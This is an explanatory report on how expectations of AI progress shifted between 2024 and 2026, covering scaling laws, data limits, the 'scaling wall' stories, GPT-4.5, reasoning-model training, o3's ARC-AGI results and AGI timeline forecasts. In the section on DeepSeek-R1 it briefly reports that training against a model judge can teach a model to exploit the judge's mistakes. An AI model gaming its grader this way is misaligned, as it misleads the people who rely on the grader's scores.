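# Swings in Expectations about AI Progress, 2024 to 2026: From a Scaling Wall to Imminent AGI

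## What do "scaling", "a wall", "AGI" and "timelines" mean?

Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, informed opinion about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing reversed several times. In November 2024 people were talking about a "scaling wall", the claim that larger training runs had stopped giving worthwhile gains. Within a few months, well-known forecasters were saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only years away. Disappointment with OpenAI's model GPT-5 and talk of an investment bubble followed in the second half of 2025. Claims that AI had begun to speed up its own development emerged in 2026, and companies were still making them when AI shares fell sharply that autumn. People on all sides used the same few terms, often in different senses, and this alone caused some of the disagreement.

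### How a language model is made

Most of the argument is about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the connections' strengths, called weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, describes how developers build these models.

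Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power, or "compute". Developers collect a vast amount of text and other data from the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The model then predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make later predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" contains a great deal of information about the world but has only been trained to continue text.

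Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on a chosen dataset, such as a large set of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People can judge the outputs, or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check can test whether the answer is right. This stage takes less compute than pre-training but a lot more human labour. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get their skill from this kind of training. They also use more test-time compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer a question.

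A developer with more chips can therefore use them for pre-training, for post-training or when running the model. The "wall" of 2024 was a claim about pre-training only. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, and that adding compute to pre-training has also continued to help.

### The scaling law

"Scaling" means training models with more parameters, data and compute. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the one before, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Before the 2020s, most researchers looked for better designs, and the idea that size alone might be enough was unfashionable until a set of measurements made it respectable.

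Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models at OpenAI that ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is prediction error. For every token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of it, and average over the text. A perfect predictor would score zero. When data was plentiful and the model was the best size for its budget, the loss followed a power law in compute:

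L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations). The value of C₀ depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning, while the exponent determines how fast performance improves with compute.

If compute grows tenfold, the constant cancels and the new loss is 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89 of the old one, a fall of about 11%. For example, a small model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers its loss to 2.67 and raises that probability to about 7%. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss by 11% of its new value, to 2.38. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million, as Forethought points out.

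The law therefore implied steeply diminishing returns from the start. With this exponent, the 70-fold jump between GPT generations should cut the loss by only about 19%.

The 11% is a rule of thumb that later work has qualified. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so a more careful formula adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this floor and treats the law as a local empirical pattern that may not hold at every scale. Leaving the floor out can make the exponent look less than half its true size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the same training data gives an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. The paper argues that a single exponent fits poorly either way, and finds about 0.115 for small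 runs and 0.032 for large ones. Taken by themselves, those two figures would mean that a tenfold increase in compute removes about 23% of the loss at small scale and 7% at large scale. The published exponents near 0.05 may average over the small and large scales.

Companies kept paying for bigger runs, Ord argues in the Forethought essay, because the returns were poor but predictable. The scaling law had held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a run would achieve before buying the chips, and the largest runs were still far below what a rich company could afford. The pay-off might also grow much faster than the loss fell, since a system able to do a large share of human work would be worth an enormous sum, and a good enough system might help to improve itself. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that training compute grew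 about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Together these multiply effective compute by about twelve each year, which lowers the loss by roughly 12% on Kaplan's exponent. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given loss but don't change the slope of the curve.

A "wall" can mean that the curve bends, so that a larger run does worse than the law predicts. It can also mean that the curve holds but companies decide the next 11% isn't worth ten times the cost. A log-log plot can rule out a bend in the curve, but it can't show whether companies will think a larger run is worth the money.

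Data is the most likely reason for the curve to bend. Kaplan and colleagues expected the need for text to grow slowly, and their formula calls for only 1.9 times as much text for ten times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Since compute is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together, ten times the compute then calls for about 3.2 times the text, and a thousand times the compute for about 32 times. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget because it was trained on four times as much data. The result showed how to use compute more efficiently, but it also made it less likely that the internet could keep supplying enough text.

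### Prediction error is not usefulness

The law predicts loss, which Kaplan's team computed mainly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The equation has no term for whether a model can fix a software bug or draft a contract. Two further steps connect loss to such abilities, and no law describes either step as precisely.

The first step is from loss to ability. GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2 and seemed to grasp concepts that the smaller model missed, although the predicted change in loss was modest. A small drop in loss can therefore come with a large gain in ability, but the next small drop may not. The second step is from ability in tests to usefulness at work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-deployment test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

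Because of these gaps, two people can look at the same model and disagree in good faith. An engineer can correctly report that loss fell as expected while customers notice little difference. Customers can also be delighted by a model whose pre-training run was no larger than the previous model's, because its post-training was better.

### AGI

In its loosest sense, AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ on which people and how much work. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines, after Müller and Bostrom, as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to measure AI against the versatility and proficiency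 of a well-educated adult, using a theory of human cognition from psychology to test for it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much stricter definition, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other forecasters define AGI by a measurable effect on the whole economy instead of by its abilities.

A system that could do the work of an average accountant, translator or paralegal, and of an average worker in most other professions, but fell well short of the best people in each field, would count as high-level machine intelligence. It would fail the AI Futures Project's test, perhaps for years. Whether it passed the economic test might depend on how quickly firms adopted it, which has little to do with the system's abilities.

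More evidence about what systems can do will not by itself settle what counts as AGI. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model had done but argued about whether it counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The same paper notes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition that suits the company's own plans. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, objected in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data, and so cannot establish general intelligence. An announcement that AGI is near tells a reader little unless the speaker defines the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement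 about dates to differing definitions, though it grants that some of the dispute is about facts.

Partly for this reason, forecasters have turned to narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would value so much that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Applying this definition still requires judging what a company would prefer, but only for one kind of work at one company.

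### Timelines

A "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the dates when AGI, or another named milestone, might arrive. Newspapers and social media usually reduce it to a single year, which can be chosen in several ways.

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. Her most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. Her median, the point by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. A headline could accurately report any of these three statements about her forecast.

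Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop. When it appeared, Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028, but that the story stayed centred on 2027 because that was still his most likely year, or mode. Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that he had pushed his forecast back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers had compared his old mode with the output of a new computer model. That output came from setting every input to its median value, which can give a different date from the median of the full range of simulations, and the inputs were those of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but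 the newspapers' comparison did not measure by how much.

A forecast can also depend on an unstated condition. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That August the project acknowledged that it had been unclear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed they would not. It now defines its dates as when a milestone would arrive if work went as fast as is technically feasible. If regulation slows the work, the actual date would be later, possibly much later. If the milestone has not arrived by 2030, a critic will first have to check whether work went that fast before calling the forecast wrong.

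Giving a forecast as a single year can hide changes in the probabilities behind it. After GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. It also gave a reasonable case for raising the chance by 2033, because tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, had made a fast and steady trend look more trustworthy. The post concluded that the reasons for lowering the chance were stronger. Still, good evidence of steady progress can make both the earliest and latest dates less likely.

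### The turning points

The directions below show whether prevailing opinion about AI's pace or prospects was rising or falling. They are not measurements, and the views of investors and AI forecasters did not always move together. Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025) reported that worries about data-centre spending pushed AI shares down in November 2025, and Cyprus Mail's *Concerns over AI bubble grow as tech stocks take a bruising* (2025) described another fall in December. NPR's *Is AI 'one big bubble'?* (2026) covered a fresh sell-off in June 2026, two months after the AI Futures Project had brought its dates forward. A far larger slide began soon after the Nasdaq's record high on 6 October 2026, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

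| Date | Direction | Turning point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Down | Press reports describe a "scaling wall" in pre-training |
| December 2024 | Up | OpenAI announces o3, a reasoning model |
| March to April 2025 | Up | METR publishes its trend in task length; *AI 2027* appears |
| July to August 2025 | Down | GPT-5 disappoints; Redwood Research lowers its odds of early automation |
| Autumn 2025 | Down | AI shares fall on fears of a bubble (Semafor, Cyprus Mail) |
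| First half of 2026 | Up, with a share sell-off in June | The AI Futures Project brings its automated-coder dates forward |
| September to December 2026 | Up in claims, down in share prices | AI companies describe AI improving itself; AI shares slide from October (CNA) |

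## Did pre-training hit a wall in 2024?

Talk of a scaling wall grew quickly after three news stories appeared within about a week in November 2024. All three relied mainly on anonymous sources, and their claims were narrower than the word "wall" suggests.

### Three reports in a week

OpenAI had been training a new model code-named Orion, and in May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Around 9 November, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that the gain was far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to OpenAI employees who had used or tested the model. Orion beat earlier models overall, but some researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, and one employee said it was stronger at language but perhaps not at coding.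 Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reprinted the main passages.

On 11 November Reuters published Hu and Tong's *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). Most of the story was about test-time compute, the technique behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, but it drew attention for a remark by Ilya Sutskever. He had co-founded OpenAI, championed scaling there and left earlier that year to start Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever told the reporters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Plateaued" is their paraphrase, and he gave no figures. His direct quotation was vaguer: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He also had a stake in the answer, because his new company was working on an alternative to bigger pre-training runs. His change of mind still carried weight, because few people had done more to make the case for scaling.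 Three unnamed sources added that researchers at major AI companies had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4.

Bloomberg's story followed on 13 November, and NDTV republished it as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Two people said that Orion had fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted, and that in late summer it had done badly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on. Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two people described trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's 3.5 family. One of them said it did better on tests than the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

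The insiders who compared Orion and 3.5 Opus with their predecessors said the new models were better, but by less than the companies had hoped. Outsiders can't check whether the models fell short of those hopes, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg had a loss figure or a test score for any of the disappointing models. OpenAI was also still post-training Orion when Bloomberg's sources spoke. The same few insiders may have talked to more than one outlet, so the three stories may not be independent.

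Altman responded on X that week that "there is no wall." OpenAI had declined to comment on the stories, and Platformer noted that he seemed to deny their implications but none of their specific claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, was more careful, saying on a podcast that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, so he had a financial interest in the answer too.

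Sutskever gave a fuller version of his argument on 13 December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while accepting an award for a 2014 paper he co-wrote. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Dastin's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024), because compute keeps growing while data does not: "we have but one internet". He called this "peak data" and compared text to fossil fuel, The Decoder reported. He also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change* (2024). He was now describing a limit some way ahead, whereas in November he had described a plateau that had already arrived. A year before the talk, he had told a podcaster that the data situation was "still quite good", as Understanding AI's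 *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts.

### Was the text running out?

Sutskever's argument depends on how much text there is and how fast companies are using it up. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated both in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later revised with figures up to 2024.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimated the supply of text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the paper estimated a total of about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is poor, and the paper assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without harming the model much. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the paper treated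 as worth up to five times as much text. These adjustments give an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets typically held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The full model, which also allows for limits on compute, gives a median year of 2028 for using up the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if companies "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than is efficient for training so that it is cheaper to run afterwards.

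By these estimates, text had not run out in 2024, when the largest known datasets amounted to a few per cent of the effective stock. But repeating the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been harder than that suggests. It meant using 70 times the compute, which calls for about eight times the text if model and data grow together as Hoffmann's team recommended. Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4's dataset at roughly 13 trillion tokens, so the next model would need about 110 trillion. Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, held about 130 trillion tokens before filtering and, on Villalobos and colleagues' quality assumptions, perhaps 50 trillion at most afterwards. A developer would have had to make up the difference by repeating text or by collecting far more than Common Crawl offered.

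The kind of text mattered as well. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion was weak at coding partly because there was too little code to train it on. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) dismissed the talk of a wall in *Scaling Laws*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, but agreed that some kinds of text were scarce. They wrote that developers had used up textbooks and documentation and were training the very largest models on less text than was efficient.

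OpenAI tried to fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning text that other models had written. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that OpenAI trained Orion partly on output from GPT-4 and o1, and that one employee worried the new model would end up resembling the old ones. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence on synthetic data mixed. Models that train repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing. The method has worked better in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answer, which makes it a poor substitute for text about the world in general.

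Private data is another possible source, but estimates of its size differ widely. Patel and colleagues write that Meta alone has about 100 times as much data as the public internet, if it can use it lawfully, but they cite no source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms hold about one quadrillion tokens and messaging apps about the same, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They counted only text, which may explain part of the difference. They also thought the private text would probably be less useful than its size suggests. Training on it would violate users' privacy and probably bring legal challenges, and social media posts are probably of lower quality than web pages. Rival companies also each hold only part of it, so a single training run is unlikely to use it all.

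They still expected scaling to continue, since companies would probably find other data or learn to use less of it before the text ran out. Sutskever agreed about the limit but was less confident that anything like today's pre-training would continue after that.

### Failed runs, small runs and models held back

Hu and Tong wrote that hardware fails during large training runs, power is short, and researchers may not know how good a model is until training ends, months later. These are good reasons for delay, but no source in the three stories said the Orion run had broken down. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI finished the initial training in September.

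A better possibility is that the run was too small to meet expectations. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reported that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training, and concluded that the other 80% was unlikely to add much. By Kaplan's exponent, the fivefold increase in compute over the rest of the run should lower the loss by about 8%, against 19% for the 70-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the 20% figure is right, the scaling law predicts roughly what was reported, a much smaller jump than the last one. The comparison is loose, because a partly trained large model isn't the same as a finished small one. Still, employees could have been truthfully disappointed with a run that went as the scaling law predicted.

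Loss may also have fallen as predicted without making the model much more useful. This would fit the reports that Orion had improved at language but not reliably at code. It is hard to test from outside because OpenAI's launch announcement gave benchmark scores but no loss figure.

Patel and colleagues had a different explanation for the missing Claude 3.5 Opus. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training it, and that it performed well and scaled as it should. Anthropic then used it, they said, to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. Sonnet improved a lot and stayed cheap to run, so Anthropic had little reason to sell the bigger model. They named no source and told readers to ignore anyone who claimed otherwise.

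Understanding AI replied that this came closer to confirming Bloomberg's story than refuting it. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained the model and not released it, and the model could have been useful for training other models but not good enough to sell. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 3.5 Opus had been dramatically better, customers would have paid for it, just as some were paying OpenAI $200 a month for the strongest version of o1. This seems right to me about 3.5 Opus, though Anthropic may also have been short of chips to serve a large model.

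### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

Understanding AI made the same argument about Orion, which OpenAI had not put on sale either. Ten weeks later, on 27 February 2025, OpenAI launched the model as GPT-4.5, at first only to subscribers on the $200 plan and to developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) identified it as Orion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gave outsiders their first measurements of the rumoured model.

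| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard model at the time, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table. The largest practical gain was in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 gave false answers 37.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's, but only 57% to 63% of the time. It scored lower than o3-mini on science, one of the two coding tests and, by a wide margin, mathematics.

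The gains over GPT-4o cannot be credited to pre-training alone, because OpenAI described the model as a step forward in both pre-training and post-training. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the compute it used, but it did say that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new abilities. If OpenAI was hinting at a tenfold increase, the scaling law would predict a fall in loss of about 11%, and the scores in the table are respectable gains for a reduction of that size.

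The price was the bigger problem. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* (DeepLearning.AI, 2025) gives it as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The output price was ten times what Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had already scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified by December 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Companies run this test with different software around the model, so the 11-point gap between the two models is approximate, but a programmer had little reason to pay ten times as much for GPT-4.5. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers.

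OpenAI seems to have been unsure how to present GPT-4.5. A leaked draft of the technical documentation said the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI removed the line from the final version and told VentureBeat that it was not accurate (*OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, 2025). The company had also announced that GPT-4.5 would be its last model without a chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that a model like o1 produces before it answers (Axios, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025).

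### Larger models since GPT-4.5

The strongest public claim for pre-training since then came with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Vinyals, who had shared the NeurIPS award with Sutskever and was now a research executive at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the team had improved both pre-training and post-training. He contradicted Sutskever on pre-training, writing that, contrary to "the popular belief that scaling is over", the difference between Gemini 2.5 and 3 was as big as Google had ever seen, with "no walls in sight".

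This is a developer praising his own product on launch day, and he did not say how much of the gain came from size. Outsiders disagreed about whether Gemini 3 was larger than its predecessor. Kellogg (2025) concluded that it was much larger, partly because Gemini 3 Pro did extremely well on factual questions, and among models with published weights, the larger ones tend to answer more of these correctly. GPT-4.5's high SimpleQA score fits the same pattern. Tunguz (2025), in *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*, claimed that both Gemini models had one trillion parameters, but gave no source.

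If Tunguz is right about the size, his title is an overstatement. Developers can improve a model without making it larger by training it on more text, choosing better text or finding a better algorithm, and only the first of these has much to do with scaling. If Kellogg is right, Gemini 3 is good evidence that making a model larger still brought a large gain, though it is impossible to say how large because post-training also improved. Either way, Gemini 3 is evidence against the idea that pre-training could no longer improve models. The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

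Sutskever had not changed his mind by November 2025. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He and Vinyals can both be right, since a method can keep producing gains for some time after its most productive years.

### Which version of the claim survived

The 2024 reports contained no evidence that the scaling curve had bent, and nobody has published any since. The stronger reading of the headlines, that bigger pre-training runs had stopped producing better models, looks wrong after GPT-4.5 and more so after Gemini 3.

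The claim that pre-training had hit a wall held up only as a claim about cost. In early 2025 a company with a fixed budget could get more from training a modest model to reason than from making a much bigger one, at least in mathematics and some kinds of programming, and o3-mini is the evidence. Patel and colleagues cited spending on data centres by Amazon, Meta and others as a sign that the people in charge still believed in scaling. That spending was a sign of belief in compute, but it is weak evidence about pre-training in particular, because the same chips can do reinforcement learning or run finished models.

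Even the version about cost is conditional, because comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini sets a large model without reasoning training against a small one with it. OpenAI said it planned to combine large-scale pre-training with reasoning training, because a model that knows more should be a better starting point for learning to reason. If so, the full return on a large pre-training run shows up only after reasoning training, and GPT-4.5's scores understate it. Gemini 3, which had both, is some support for this.

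The question of a data limit is still open. The window Villalobos and colleagues gave for reaching it began in 2026, and their median year is 2028. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company reaches the limit, because the developers of the largest models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, have not disclosed how much text they use.

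## What did o3 show in December 2024, and why did the mood reverse?

The November 2024 stories about a scaling wall were about pre-training, and OpenAI had already published evidence of another way to turn compute into ability. It had released an early version of o1 that September, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each answer. The mood turned only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3.

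### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI has kept most of its method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a method simple enough to follow step by step.

DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model without post-training. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a single numerical answer or a programming task with tests. The model had to write out its reasoning before its answer. It made 16 attempts at each problem, which differed because a model picks each token partly at random. A program then rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for using the right format, without grading the reasoning itself.

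The training algorithm compares the 16 attempts with one another. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward r measured against the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 use the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, with limits that keep each update small. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason good pre-training still matters.

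DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 problems in each, and the model made about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not asked for longer answers. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, presumably because attempts that did so were right more often.

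The method produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. It works best where a program can check the answer. For general requests, DeepSeek had to use another model as the judge, and it found that too much training against such a judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Spending compute on the answer

A developer can also spend more compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many attempts and choosing one. In OpenAI's AIME tests, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt and 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. o1 solved 74.4% and 83.3%. Taking the most common answer helps little when a model is rarely right, so most of o1's lead came from its training and the longer reasoning that went with it.

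Voting also has a limit, with gains flattening before 100 attempts, according to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026). Going further requires a better way to choose an answer. When OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick among 1,000 attempts, o1 reached 93%.

This mattered in late 2024 because neither method needs more text from the internet. The model generates its own training material, and the developer has to supply only problems and a way to check the answers. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, described the original scaling laws as exchanging training compute for better predictions, and the new ones as exchanging test-time compute for better decisions. It claimed that this removed "one of the last hard barriers to AGI".

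The evidence that reinforcement learning scales this way comes mostly from OpenAI. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reported that more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering "consistently boosts" results in coding. When it released o3 to the public in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both kinds of compute another tenfold and still saw clear gains. These are a developer's claims about its own products. DeepSeek's run is better evidence that the training works, but it doesn't show how far the gains continue.

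### The announcement

The o3 result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can handle problems it has not met before. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A single unstated rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, and none requires language or facts about the world, so a model can't rely on remembering text.

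Language models did very badly at this. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, write that the best score by any system stayed around 34% while developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. A competition with over a million dollars in prizes then raised the best score to 55.5%. The test was still unbeaten on 5 December 2024, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, the competition's technical report. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) published these results for o3:

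| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | 100 unpublished puzzles | 400 public puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| High compute (about 172 times as much) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o had scored 5% and GPT-3 had scored zero.

On the unpublished puzzles, both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. It roughly halved the share of those puzzles that o3 failed, from 24.3% to 12.5%, and did the same on the public set. The 172-fold increase in compute is between seven and eight doublings, so each doubling removed, on average, only about 9% of the remaining failures.

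The cost of these runs is uncertain, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 and ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, a blog post published the same day by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), used the first published figure of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles to estimate that the high-compute run cost about $1.1 million. For the 100 unpublished puzzles, published estimates range from $26 to $200 a puzzle at low compute and from $4,560 to $20,000 at high compute. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The 75.7% score qualified for the public leaderboard because the run cost less than $10,000, but at $200 a puzzle it would have cost $20,000.

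Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He called it a genuine breakthrough and said the result was more than brute force. But he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He expected o3 to score below 30% on a harder version of the test, even at high compute, and a smart person with no training to score over 95%. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

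His praise did more for o3 than any other scientist's, but his post also supported part of the case for a wall. Like Sutskever, he thought that making pre-trained models bigger was not enough. He argued that no amount of extra compute would have got these scores out of GPT-4, and that further progress depended on new ideas.

o3 also scored 96.7% on AIME, against 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on the science test GPQA, against 78.0% for o1, according to notes Willison took during the broadcast. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that OpenAI claimed 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, where the previous best was about 2%. At first OpenAI gave access only to a limited number of safety and security researchers, so almost everyone else was reacting to the scores alone.

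### From a wall to AGI in three months

In early January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "Near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is the point at which AI passes human intelligence. Around the same time he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. On 19 January Axios reported that an unnamed company was preparing "Ph.D.-level super-agents", and that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were excited and spooked. Altman replied the next day that the hype on Twitter was "out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it in the next month. Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune newsletter *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Altman's own story had contributed to the hype.

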